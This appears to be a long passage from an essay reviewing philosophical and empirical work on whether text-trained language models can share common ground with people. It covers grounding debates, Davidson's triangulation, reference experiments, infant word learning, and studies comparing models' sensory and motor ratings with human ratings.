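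Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. They aren't necessary because judges can supply the standard through text alone. Their example of images being insufficient is CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match pictures with captions. Its training rewards correct pairing but doesn't clearly reward tracking the world beyond that. Their example for bodies is SayCan, a Google system in which a language model breaks an instruction into steps for a robot. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model, so on this account the body added nothing to the model's grounding. The workshop is arranged in the same way, so even repeated failures by the arm, such as knocking a jar to the floor, wouldn't affect what the model's states are for unless somebody trained the model on the results.

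Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting values happen to match a trained model's exactly. It would give the same answers, but the account has the strange consequence that its states would represent nothing, because they would have no history and therefore no function. An overseer could find no difference between the two models' work. She needs a model that tracks things reliably, and its having been trained to do so is only one reason to expect that it will.

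### Whether text and images share a structure

The third argument is based on which words people use together. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) takes it from Anders Søgaard, who gives the example that people describing a hiking trip are likely to mention mountains, trails and camping, because these go together on hikes. A model that learns which words occur together therefore learns something about which things occur together. Søgaard argues that the arrangement of words inside a model can come to match people's picture of the world, and that a computer could in this way learn from raw text what at least some words refer to.

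If this is right, models trained separately on text and on images should arrange concepts in similar ways, since both kinds of data reflect what people experience. Ramidi and Scharp collect studies that support this. In one, Schnaus and colleagues matched an image model's categories with a language model's words, using only the similarities within each model and no examples of correct pairs. They matched up to 100 percent of a set of ten categories correctly. A version of the method that scales better labeled 51.1 percent of pictures correctly in a standard test where guessing would get 10 percent. Roads and Love found that the correct matching became easier to identify as the number of concepts grew, as one would expect if a large vocabulary has far fewer symmetries than four colors on a wheel.

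Ramidi and Scharp think the octopus could use this to solve its problem. If it had a camera, it could arrange its pictures by similarity and look for the best match with the islanders' words. It could then produce a picture of a coconut without having seen one. But an octopus with a camera would no longer be learning from text alone. Ramidi and Scharp also suggest, without defending it in detail, that the right patterns with the right causes are enough for meaning on their own.

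Ramidi and Scharp reject a bolder claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. It holds that models trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. Ramidi and Scharp object that "dragon" has much the same neighbors in English as in Portuguese, even though dragons don't exist. They think the shared structure comes from how people experience and describe the world. That kind of structure would be more useful for common ground, because an overseer shares human experience and stories with the people who wrote the text.

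How much structure text and images share depends on the measurement. The original test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each item *i*, an image model finds the *k* pictures most similar to its picture, and a text model finds the *k* captions most similar to its caption. The score is the average share of items that appear on both lists:

*s* = average over *i* of |N_image(*i*) ∩ N_text(*i*)| / *k*

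*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 with *k* = 10, so the lists shared between one and two of their ten items on average. Chance would give about 0.01. When the lists were drawn from 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008, which is still far above chance for a collection of that size but is very little agreement.

Koepke and colleagues explain the drop with pictures of cars. In a small collection, the closest match to a car may be any other car, so both models select it. In a large one, the image model can match it to a car in the same pose, while the text model matches it to a caption naming the same car model, so the two disagree even though both matches are sensible. Two image models, or two text models, kept much more of their agreement as the collection grew. Agreement between text and images held steady only when the lists of closest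 matches grew too, to 1 percent of the collection. The two kinds of model therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange things differently within them. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail can't explain the whole difference.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) also found, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that larger models can score higher on similarity measures even when they have nothing in common. Their representations have more dimensions, which produces more accidental similarity on many measures. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match between any two. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the pairs and counting only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. The apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, but agreement about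 close neighbors remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbors out of 1,024 is already a coarse measure.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that some overall structure also survives the correction. For each model, the researchers linked all the items into the network with the shortest total length, then counted the links that two models' networks shared. This overlap generally grew with model size. When they also required the lengths of the links to agree, the overlap shrank and the trend flattened. As models grow, they may therefore represent more of the same things as related, while matching much less well on how closely related those things are.

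These results are limited evidence of what a text-only model knows, because two systems can arrange information differently and still give the same answers. A model may have the information despite a low score, or be unable to use it despite a high one. The car example is still relevant to the workshop, because image models group things by details like the pose of a car or the position of a bracket, which people often leave out when they write.

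### From reference to common ground

None of these arguments is meant to show that a model understands anything, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say so explicitly about theirs. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), by the philosopher David Chalmers, argues that there could be a "pure thinker," a being with no senses that can still think, for example about mathematics. If so, a text-only model's lack of senses doesn't by itself show that it can't think or understand. But mathematics is a favorable case, because a pure thinker could prove a theorem without ever finding out that a bracket had moved.

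Luke's case shows why a model may not have common ground with anyone even if its words refer and its states are about the world. Suppose he tells a classmate, "I'm writing my essay on Peano's big result." She knows Peano for his axioms of arithmetic and offers to lend Luke her notes on them. Both have referred to Peano, but Luke means the incompleteness proof, and she has no idea that he credits Peano with it. Each wrongly takes the essay's topic to be common ground.

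Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this point, noting that two speakers may connect the same word to the world differently because they have perceived and learned different things, and that the speakers then have to work out a common way of using it in conversation. Mandelkern and Linzen set aside the closely related question of whether the model itself refers, as opposed to its words. This question matters a great deal for an instruction like "move that one," because the history of the word "that" doesn't determine which object the overseer has in mind.

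Their argument depends on whether models belong to a speech community, but in a different sense from the community membership that Clark and Marshall treat as their first source of common ground. Luke belongs to the community in the sense that his use of "Peano" traces back to Peano, although he knows almost nothing about the man. This kind of membership gives an overseer no reason to assume that a model knows what other members know.

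Even a model with all the knowledge that other members have could fail to interpret an overseer's "that one," because it would also have to infer that the overseer has just noticed something and is writing as if the model had noticed it too.

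## The view that common ground comes from shared attention and interaction

Suppose someone gives the workshop model a camera, and it sees the bracket slide. It now has much the same information about the bracket as the overseer, but neither knows whether the other noticed the slide. On the third view, this is why neither sight nor text is enough for common ground. Two parties have to create it together by attending to the same thing, responding to each other and clearing up misunderstandings. If the model asks "the bracket that just slid?" and the overseer answers "yes," they have established common ground about the slide. A model without a camera could establish most of that common ground by asking which object she means.

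The philosopher Donald Davidson held a strong version of this view, that a creature that had never interacted with another could not think at all. Psychologists who study conversation defend a more modest version, that people who can already think establish common ground about particular things by interacting.

### Two lionesses and a gazelle

Davidson, in *Externalisms*, starts with a solitary creature that reacts the same way whenever it sees a cow. The causes of this reaction include the cow, the light from it, a pattern on the creature's retina and activity in its brain. An observer would naturally take the reaction to be about cows, but nothing about the creature alone settles which of these causes it is about. The creature also can't make a mistake, because if it reacts the same way to a fake cow, its reaction may simply cover both real cows and fakes.

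Davidson's solution is to add a second creature. He imagines watching a lioness stalk a gazelle. He assumes that she is responding to the gazelle, partly because the gazelle caught his own attention. If a second lioness joins the hunt, he can look for a cause that their responses have in common. That cause is the gazelle, since each lioness has her own retinas and receives different rays of light.

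So far, only the observer can tell when one lioness responds differently from the other. When the lionesses cooperate to corner the gazelle, each watches the other as well as the gazelle. Each comes to associate the other's movements with the gazelle, and can notice when the other reacts unusually, perhaps because she is badly placed to see it. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* draws this as a triangle, with the shared object at the top, a line from it to each party, and their responses to each other as the base. The shared object determines what the responses are about, and the parties' responses to each other allow for the idea that one of them is mistaken.

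Davidson thinks that thought and language require such a triangle and also the idea that a belief can be false. An African bird that likes honey leads people to beehives, corrects their course, and gets a share after they break open the hive. Davidson sees no reason to credit the bird with beliefs, because nothing suggests that it has the idea of a false belief. He thinks creatures need language to have that idea, and he doubts that anyone can explain this last step in simpler terms.

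In the workshop, the triangle of overseer, model and object is incomplete because the overseer responds to the bracket itself, while the model responds to a description of it. When the overseer sees the arm reach for the jar, she learns how the model interpreted her, but the model gets no such evidence about her.

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, doubts that a second creature is necessary. He imagines seeing what looks like a man on a hillside, then walking closer and finding only a small withered tree. A person who remembers the first look has two perspectives on the same spot and can conclude that the first was mistaken. Ludwig also suggests that having a concept depends on what someone can do with it now, not on how they acquired it. Montminy, in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, similarly argues that Davidson shows at most that a thinker must be capable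 of triangulating, not that it must already have done so. Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, defends the social account against Ludwig's doubts.

If Ludwig and Montminy are right, learning from text without a partner doesn't disqualify a model, because what matters is what it can do with a partner now. The hillside example also suggests a simple improvement to the workshop. If the software kept the previous scene description along with the latest, the model could compare them and infer that the bracket had moved, though it would still have no evidence that the overseer had noticed.

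### Knowing which thing "that" means

Researchers who study joint attention ask how two people know they are attending to the same thing. Brinck connects this question to Davidson's by interpreting triangulation as joint attention. The philosopher John Campbell, in *Reference and Consciousness* (2002), argues that a hearer knows what "that" refers to by consciously attending to the thing. He discusses blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can guess well above chance about what is there. If a speaker refers to something in the blind area as "that," a patient might guess its position correctly. Campbell thinks she still wouldn't know which thing the speaker meant, though she would if she could see it.

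In later work, Campbell adds that when two people look at something together, each experiences the other as attending to it too. He treats this experience as basic rather than built up from beliefs about each other's beliefs. That would explain how people avoid working through Clark and Marshall's endless list of conditions.

The text-only model is like the blindsight patient in that it receives correct information about the bracket's position without experiencing the bracket. Campbell may be right that this is not enough to understand the word "that." But the overseer mainly needs the arm to pick up the right object, and a patient who always guessed correctly could pick up the right object too.

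The psychologist Michael Tomasello emphasizes shared goals more. Tomasello and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding and sharing intentions*, argued that other apes understand a good deal about what others want and see, but that humans are unusual in wanting to share goals and attention. Liebal, Tomasello and colleagues (2009), in *Infants use shared experience to interpret pointing gestures*, tested whether infants interpret a person's pointing using what they have done with that person. Two adults each shared a different activity with an infant, and then one of them pointed at an object. Infants of 18 months responded to fit the activity they had shared with that adult, but infants of 14 months did so only in a simpler version of the task.

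Infants also seem to want others to understand them. *Grounding as a Collaborative Process* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2021) describes one-year-olds who ask for something, such as a doll, and are misunderstood. If a frustrated adult then hands over every toy, the baby may still pick out the doll and repeat "doll!" Benotti and Blackburn conclude that babies want to be understood as well as to get what they asked for. A baby might also repeat the word out of pleasure at having the doll, but that wouldn't explain why babies change their signals when the first attempt fails.

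A shared activity could also help the workshop model. If the model and the overseer had spent the morning retrieving objects the arm knocked loose, the model would have good reason to find out which object had just moved, even with the same scene description.

### From "a person who's ice skating" to "the ice skater"

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) argue that a reference in conversation isn't complete until the listener accepts the phrase the speaker presents. She can accept it by saying "okay" or by letting the conversation move on. If she can't accept it, she and the speaker correct or expand it until she can. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs reject what they call the literary model of reference, in which the speaker chooses a phrase and the listener works out alone what it refers to, as a reader would.

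To study this process, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs seated eight pairs of students with an opaque screen between partners. Both partners had the same 12 cards, each showing an abstract figure made of geometric shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange hers the same way. They could talk as much as they liked, and they did the task six times, with a new order each time.

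One director began by comparing a figure to a person ice skating with two arms out in front. By the sixth round, "the ice skater" was enough. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their average number of turns fell from 3.7 to about one. The simplest exchange, in which the director identifies a figure and the matcher accepts at once, accounted for 18 percent of placements in the first round and 84 percent in the last. The pairs' error rate was 2 percent.

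Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs found that directors' descriptions got shorter by 4.6 words with each position in the first round, but by only 0.4 in the sixth, when the pairs already had short names that worked. The number of remaining cards fell equally fast in both rounds, so it can't explain the difference. Practice at describing the figures isn't the whole explanation either, because earlier research had found that people shorten repeated descriptions less when they talk into a tape recorder.

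The partners could identify a figure without seeing it the same way. One pair never agreed on what a certain figure looked like, so the director called it "your monk and my machine-gun." Each knew how the other saw it, so they could still find the card.

The screen kept the students from seeing each other's cards, so conversation can evidently achieve much of what a shared view would. But each student could see a copy of every figure and knew that the other had the same set, so the experiment doesn't show that conversation can replace seeing. A text-only model would need some substitute for its own set of cards. Later experiments have put AI systems in the matcher's role.

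Whether people type or speak also affects how they check that they understand each other. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe a study by Cohen in which one person told another how to assemble a water pump, by telephone or by keyboard. Both groups worked to establish what they were referring to, but instructors on the telephone were more likely to ask their partners to identify a part before going on. Making fewer of these checks increases the risk of what Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022), in *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*, call false agreement, in which partners with different views of a scene wrongly think they have settled on the same thing. An overseer who types "that one" and reads "okay" could easily make this mistake.

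### What infants learn from a speaker's gaze

If interaction helps establish what words mean, it should affect how children learn them. In 1991, the psychologist Dare Baldwin taught new words for unfamiliar toys to 64 infants between 16 and 19 months old. Sometimes the experimenter looked at and named the toy that the infant was already looking at, and sometimes she looked at and named a different one. In the second situation, infants who attached the new word to the toy they were looking at would get its meaning wrong. The infants learned the words in the first situation and showed no tendency to make that mistake in the second.

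Infants find it easier to avoid linking a new word to the wrong toy than to link it to the right one. In a later study, Baldwin found that only infants of 18 to 19 months linked the word to the toy the speaker was looking at. Infants of 14 to 15 months failed to form stable links even when the speaker named the toy the infants were already looking at. Baldwin asked half the infants which toy they liked, to check that they weren't just picking favorites.

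In another of Baldwin's tasks, the experimenter hid two toys in separate buckets, looked into one and said "Modi!" She then showed the child the toy from the *other* bucket first. Children still reliably chose the toy from the bucket she had looked into. *Grounding Word Learning in Space* offers a simpler explanation, which doesn't require that the children understood what she meant. Each toy was always on the same side of the table, so children could have linked the word to a place and then to the toy that appeared there.

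A study with a hidden speaker, described in *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition*, is harder to explain this way. Children heard a new word either from an adult who was looking at the toy with them or from one they couldn't see, who they thought was on the phone. They seemed to learn the word only from the adult they could see. The same paper notes that people also learn a great deal from things merely occurring together. *Nonverbal Action Interpretation Guides Novel Word Disambiguation in 12-Month-Olds* cautions that gaze and pointing draw infants' attention to an object, so very young infants might learn its name without understanding that the speaker is referring to it.

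*Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) compared how well infants learned speech sounds from live and recorded speakers. American infants of about nine months spent twelve sessions of 25 minutes with Mandarin speakers who read and played with them. Afterwards, they could distinguish two Mandarin speech sounds about as well as infants raised in Taiwan. Other infants got the same amount of Mandarin from video or audio recordings and did no better than infants who had heard only English. The live speakers could respond to the infants, but they were probably also more interesting to watch, so the study doesn't isolate what made the difference. It also tested only whether infants could tell sounds apart, so it doesn't show whether they learned what any words meant.

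Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, provide the best evidence against this view. They trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, along with transcripts of what people said to him. The model learned to match video frames with words spoken at about the same time. Nothing in it represented gaze, intentions or other people. When the researchers gave it a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

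This shows that a learner can pick up some word meanings without working out what speakers are looking at or trying to do, but not that joint attention played no part. The camera pointed roughly where the child was facing, and parents often talk about whatever their child is looking at, so the recordings came partly from joint attention even though the model didn't represent it. Earlier researchers supplied information about joint attention directly. *Pragmatically Framed Cross-Situational Noun Learning Using Computational Reinforcement Models* describes a recording in which a caregiver says that the kitty-cat goes meow. A baby, a Big Bird toy, a rattle and a book were also in view, and the researchers marked the cat by hand as what the caregiver and infant were both attending to.

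The result doesn't support the view that text is enough, because the model learned from images. No one tested whether it could hold a conversation either, and choosing a picture of a cat is quite different from finding out which of two cats someone means.

### Taking part in a shared world

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) applies a similar idea to chatbots. Alice asks her partner Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. Bob knows that Alice is asking, what she probably wants to know, and that his answer will affect what she believes. If they disagree, they can look at a map or ask somebody. A simple chatbot gives the same answer without any of this. Shanahan writes that people can "triangulate" on reality because they live in the same world as the people they talk to.

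Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that he was asking when it is appropriate to use the word "belief." He was not claiming, as some readers thought, that a machine that predicts words could never have beliefs. In his example, a person can look into a pot to see whether it contains water and change what she says, but a simple chatbot can't. Shanahan thinks the need for caution in using the word lessens as developers add vision, tools and a body.

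*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) arranges the sources a system can learn language from in five levels: small text collections, the internet, perception, physical action and social life. A learner reaches the last level only if it has to cooperate with a human to achieve its goals. A toddler who tries out "You're so lame!" learns something from the reaction that no definition contains. Bisk and colleagues objected that the chatbots of 2020 often didn't learn from individual experiences, and that their surroundings didn't last long enough for them to learn the effects of what they said. They were too pessimistic about text. For example, if a driver parks a car in a compact space because "it" looked big enough, "it" is the space, but if "it" looked small enough, "it" is the car. They thought text-only learners still had trouble working this out, but current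 models do it easily.

Benotti and Blackburn object to leaving social life until last. They argue that linking words to perceptions is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning, because human sight and memory are unreliable and people settle what they mean by negotiating. They think there is reason to credit a system's words with meaning if it commits itself to negotiating this way when perception or memory fails. Of the arguments for this view, theirs is the most favorable to a text-only model, since such a model can negotiate through text.

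The systems Benotti and Blackburn tried in 2020 handled corrections badly. A text adventure game told the player that a purse held seven gold coins and then that it held eighty-one. When the player asked which was right, the game started describing an inn. A Facebook chatbot called BlenderBot took "Blender" to mean a program for making 3D graphics. When the user corrected it, it replied "Oh, I see," but two turns later it said it used the chatbot Blender to make 3D models. Current chatbots usually handle corrections like these without difficulty, so by Benotti and Blackburn's standard they come much closer to having common ground.

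Their other recommendation, that systems reveal their limitations so that people can adapt, is still useful. In the workshop, a good reply would be "I can't see the bench, and my information is a few seconds old. Do you mean the jar or the bracket?" The overseer then knows why the question was necessary and can describe things differently next time.

### Whether chat, tools and feedback count

*The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) argues that language is mainly social and needs both senders and receivers, and that a model's output looks impressive partly because human readers project meaning onto it. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that language models have no stable representation of common ground, and that a reliable system would need an explicit one built with conventional software. An explicit representation would be easier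 to inspect, but people maintain common ground without one that anyone else can read, and a chat transcript already gives both parties a stable record of what they have said.

A stronger objection is that typed conversation about a bracket has no object that both parties can observe. But sometimes the object is text, as when an overseer and a text-only model edit a contract together. Both can read the contract, and each can read and respond to the other's changes. This completes Davidson's triangle of two parties and a shared object, leaving aside his other requirements for thought, and the model's lack of sight hardly matters in this case.

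Tool use extends this beyond documents. A model that can request a reading from a water sensor can check whether Shanahan's pot is full. Davidson suggests that people who understand error change their minds because a new view fits further observations better, not just because others disagree. A model that runs a program, finds that its prediction was wrong and revises its explanation at least behaves this way. Shanahan objects that the language model itself is still a sequence predictor when it consults outside sources, though he allows that consulting them makes talk of belief more compelling for the system as a whole. The overseer deals with the whole system, so that may be enough for her purposes. But, as with the scene descriptions, the tools' results can become common ground only once she has seen them.

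Developers also train models on people's judgments of the models' answers. This resembles the way adults correct children, and it makes a model's answers depend on how people respond. Davidson's account suggests that this is not enough for common ground. Sunflowers all turn toward the sun without following a rule, and punishing a creature that fails to conform teaches it only that others dislike what it did. Shanahan similarly describes the trained model as still predicting human text, but favoring words that users and raters would approve of.

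Yet Davidson also thinks that correction alone can't give children the idea of error, and that probably no one can say how they get it. His argument therefore can't show that a model trained on corrections lacks the idea. Training on tasks with checkable answers also avoids part of the problem, since whether a program runs doesn't depend on what the judges prefer.

Even if feedback could teach a model what error is, it would not create common ground with this overseer, because it came from people she has never met, who had earlier judged other conversations. Their judgments may have made the model more likely to ask "the jar or the bracket?", but it can learn which one she means only from her answer.

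## How much sensory knowledge can be learned from language

The three views first disagree about how much a learner without senses can learn about how things look, sound and feel. If text leaves most of this out, a text-only model lacks much of what an overseer takes for granted about jars and brackets, even before anything happens on the bench. If text contains most of it, the model may lack only knowledge of what is currently happening on the bench. To test this, researchers ask models and people the same questions about colors, sounds or words and measure how closely their answers agree.

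### Colors, tones and tastes

An early test, *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021), examined how BERT and two similar text-trained models internally arranged 18 common English color terms. It compared these arrangements with a color chart on which distance corresponds to how different two colors look. The models' arrangements matched the chart only weakly, but more than chance would explain. BERT placed violet near purple, lavender and pink and far from olive and black, as the chart does. The match shows that text contains some of the structure of color vision, though it doesn't by itself connect the words to the colors.

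Larger models later did much better. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the similarity of pairs of items from 0 to 1. They compared the average ratings with people's ratings or, for loudness and taste, with how often people confused the two items. Four of the six "modalities" belong to hearing.

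| Domain | What people compared | Best model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | GPT-4 | .92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | GPT-3.5 | .89 |
| Color | 14 colors | GPT-4 | .89 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | GPT-4 | .57 |
| Taste | 10 flavors | GPT-3.5 | .54 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | GPT-3.5 | .42 |

A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. A low correlation can reflect disagreement among the human raters as well as errors by the model. When Marjieh and colleagues split the people who rated consonants into two halves, the halves' ratings correlated at only .46, so GPT-4's .57 was about as high as anyone could expect. For pitch, the halves' ratings correlated at .90.

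The models also reproduced some well-known facts about perception. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as especially similar, and the models rated such pairs as more similar than pairs slightly closer together or farther apart. Russian has separate everyday words for blue and light blue, and GPT-4 used both when it named colors in Russian. In English it overused "turquoise," which was its most frequent choice for 46 of 330 color samples, compared with 15 for people.

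When asked to explain its pitch ratings, GPT-4 wrote about octaves and frequency ratios. A deaf person who had learned that doubling a frequency raises a tone by an octave could calculate similar ratings.

### Why matching people's ratings is not recognition

The models in this study received each color as a hex code, the notation web pages use for colors, such as #FF0000 for pure red. They never received an actual color or sound. Someone had already measured each color and written down the result. In the workshop, the camera software does the measuring, and a model that rates colors well from their codes would still depend on it.

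Suppose a woman has read dozens of books about wine but never drunk any. She could rate a Riesling as closer to a Sauvignon Blanc than to a Malbec, and her ratings might correlate closely with those of professional tasters. If someone blindfolded her and handed her a glass of each, she probably couldn't tell which was which.

A correlation also doesn't measure how large the ratings are. If people rate three pairs at .9, .5 and .1 and a model rates them at .5, .3 and .1, the correlation is 1, although the model badly underrates the most similar pair. Because Marjieh and colleagues compared the models only with average ratings, we can infer little about any one person from their results. A color-blind overseer may see a red wire and a green wire as alike, whatever the average rating is.

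A recognition test has to show the model an object, not just describe it. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) showed models pairs of photographs from a set of 360 rocks and asked how similar the rocks looked. From the answers, they inferred the dimensions each model seemed to use to compare rocks. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, these matched human dimensions at about .93 for lightness and .86 for grain size. The match was only .32 for how red or green a rock was, though it rose to .80 when the analysis allowed two more dimensions. GPT-4o had to find these properties in the photographs, which a text-only model can't do.

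### 4,442 words on 18 scales

Ordinary words provide a broader test than colors and tones. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used human ratings from two existing surveys. In the first, 829 people rated words on scales such as how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine their meanings are. The researchers used seven of these scales, which they called non-sensorimotor. In the second, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word refers to through six senses (sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body) and through actions of five parts of the body (leg, arm, torso, mouth and the rest of the head). The two surveys together provided 18 scales and had 4,442 words in common.

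The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. At first the models replied that they had no bodies and so couldn't experience anything by moving or sensing. The researchers then asked how much "human beings" experience each thing, which made the task more like predicting a survey. This question is more useful for common ground because an overseer needs the model to know what people sense, whether or not the model senses anything itself.

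GPT-4's ratings correlated with average human ratings at .93 for pleasantness and .91 for how easy something is to imagine. The correlations were lower for touch (.76) and arm movements (.66), which were two of its better bodily scales.

People also disagree with each other, so Xu and colleagues next checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

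| Model | Learned from | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The sensory and motor scales had far fewer pairs of people to compare. This should have made a model's shortfall harder to detect, yet the models fell short on most of those scales.

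Looking at one scale at a time can miss how a concept fits together. People may rate both pasta and roses as things they smell, but pasta is still much more like noodles than like roses. Xu and colleagues therefore used representational similarity analysis, which compares whole patterns of similarity. For the senses, it treats each word as a list of six ratings and calculates the distance between two words *x* and *y* as

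*d*(*x*, *y*) = √[(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + … + (*x*₆ − *y*₆)²].

It measures how far apart the two words in every pair are, once with a person's ratings and once with the model's. It then ranks the pairs in each set from closest to farthest apart and correlates the two rankings.

For example, suppose a person rates pasta 4 for sight, 5 for taste and 3 for smell; noodles 4, 5 and 2; and roses 4, 1 and 5. Pasta is then 1 away from noodles and about 4.5 away from roses, and noodles are 5 away from roses. If a model's ratings were all one point lower, the distances would be the same and the model would get a perfect score. The method therefore tests whether the model relates things to each other as people do, not whether it uses the scale the same way.

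For the two OpenAI models together, agreement with people was about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales than on the non-sensorimotor ones, and about 0.21 lower on the motor scales. For the two Google models, the corresponding drops were about 0.23 and 0.22. Only the weakness on motor features appears clearly in both families, so the steady decline that Xu and colleagues describe, from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor features, fits neither family well by this measure. The results changed little when the researchers controlled for how concrete or abstract each word was.

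Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness on motor features. People may seldom write about movement, or knowledge of movement may depend on having a body. The two explanations are hard to separate because people have little reason to write down what everyone with a body already knows. Someone who describes carrying a heavy box upstairs will probably mention the stairs and the box but not what her torso was doing.

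### Whether images made the difference

GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, so Xu and colleagues asked whether images explained their advantage over GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. They first measured how closely people's ratings on each scale follow their ratings for sight. Ratings of how easy a thing is to imagine follow them quite closely (.69), while ratings for taste hardly do (.01). For each scale, they then calculated how much agreement with people had improved between the two models:

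gain = *z*(*r* for GPT-4) − *z*(*r* for GPT-3.5), where *z*(*r*) = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)].

The function *z* stretches correlations close to 1, where a small increase is harder to achieve. The gains were largest on the scales most closely connected with sight, as we would expect if images helped. The strength of that connection accounted for 70 percent of the variation in the OpenAI gains and 26 percent in the Google gains.

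This is better evidence than a simple comparison of two models, because an equal improvement on every scale could not produce the pattern. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than image training, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the companies disclosed too little to separate the causes. A larger model, or one trained on more text, might also improve most on the visual scales. In their follow-up check, the text-only model DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4. Marjieh and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-4 improved no more on color than on pitch or taste.

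Evidence from newer models also suggests that images are not necessary. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models a survey in which people had rated 751 English nouns on 14 scales. On the five sensory scales, ratings from the version of Meta's text-only Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had an average correlation of −.16 with people's ratings. For the version with 70 billion, the correlation was .73. Increasing a model's size can therefore greatly improve its sensory ratings without any training on images.

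The same study includes two pairs of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In each pair, one model takes only text and the other also takes images. With 8 billion parameters, the text-only model reached .81 on the sensory scales and the other reached .30. With 4 billion parameters, the figures were .32 and .19. A model evidently doesn't need images to predict people's sensory ratings well. The results don't show that images make the predictions worse, because the models in each pair may differ in other ways.

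The best models did better, with Gemini 3 Flash at .89 and Claude Opus 4.6 at .87. Both accept images, and both already have successors. The title of Xu and colleagues' paper, which says that ungrounded models fail to recover sensory features, is therefore out of date for sensory ratings.

The earlier study's finding has held up better for movement, although the evidence is thin because it comes from a single motor scale, on self-motion. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only .39 on that scale, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored .12. Larger models did not reliably do better, and the best score, .69, came from Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model.

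### A model that learned only to predict text

Most of these models were trained further on people's judgments of their answers, and the judges may have passed on things they knew from experience. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using a version of Llama 3 trained only to predict the next piece of text. They gave it descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and recorded its internal state just before it produced the matching word, in this case "moon." They tested how well these internal states predicted what people think about the same things.

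The model's states were very good at predicting people's ratings of named things, such as how fast or large various animals are, with a median correlation of .82 across 52 combinations of a category and a feature. They were less good at predicting which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out. They predicted 52 percent of these choices, compared with 33 percent for guessing and a limit of about 68 percent set by the inconsistency of people's own choices. The predictions were least accurate when people had chosen mainly by color or texture.

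Some of that gap probably comes from the pictures. A person may pick out a mug because the one in the photograph is bright red, but a general description of a mug doesn't include that color. The model may have learned that mugs come in many colors, but it can't determine the color of this one. It has the same difficulty with the sliding bracket.

### What models mention when nobody asks

A model's answers may leave out things it has learned. In their main experiments, Chlapanis and colleagues gave models abstract nouns and asked for the first few things that came to mind. For "sympathy," the answers might be "hug," "friends," "joy" and "sun." Another model sorted the answers into four kinds: sensing and movement, feelings and other internal states, social life, and mere verbal association. The results were nearly the same when human coders did the sorting.

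The researchers compared the models' answers for 293 nouns with answers people had given in an earlier study. For each kind of answer, they calculated its share of the answers for each noun, then correlated the models' shares with the people's. The best of the 21 models had an average correlation of .38, compared with an estimated .97 between two groups of people. The people had answered in German and the models in English, which may explain part of the gap. But a second experiment, with different words and a different way of sorting the answers, produced similar correlations of .37 for the best model and .92 for people.

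Feelings and other internal states made up 32.5 percent of people's answers, but 13.5 percent of those from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and less than 8 percent of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models instead gave far more verbal associations. They mentioned sensing and movement about as often as people did, but for different words.

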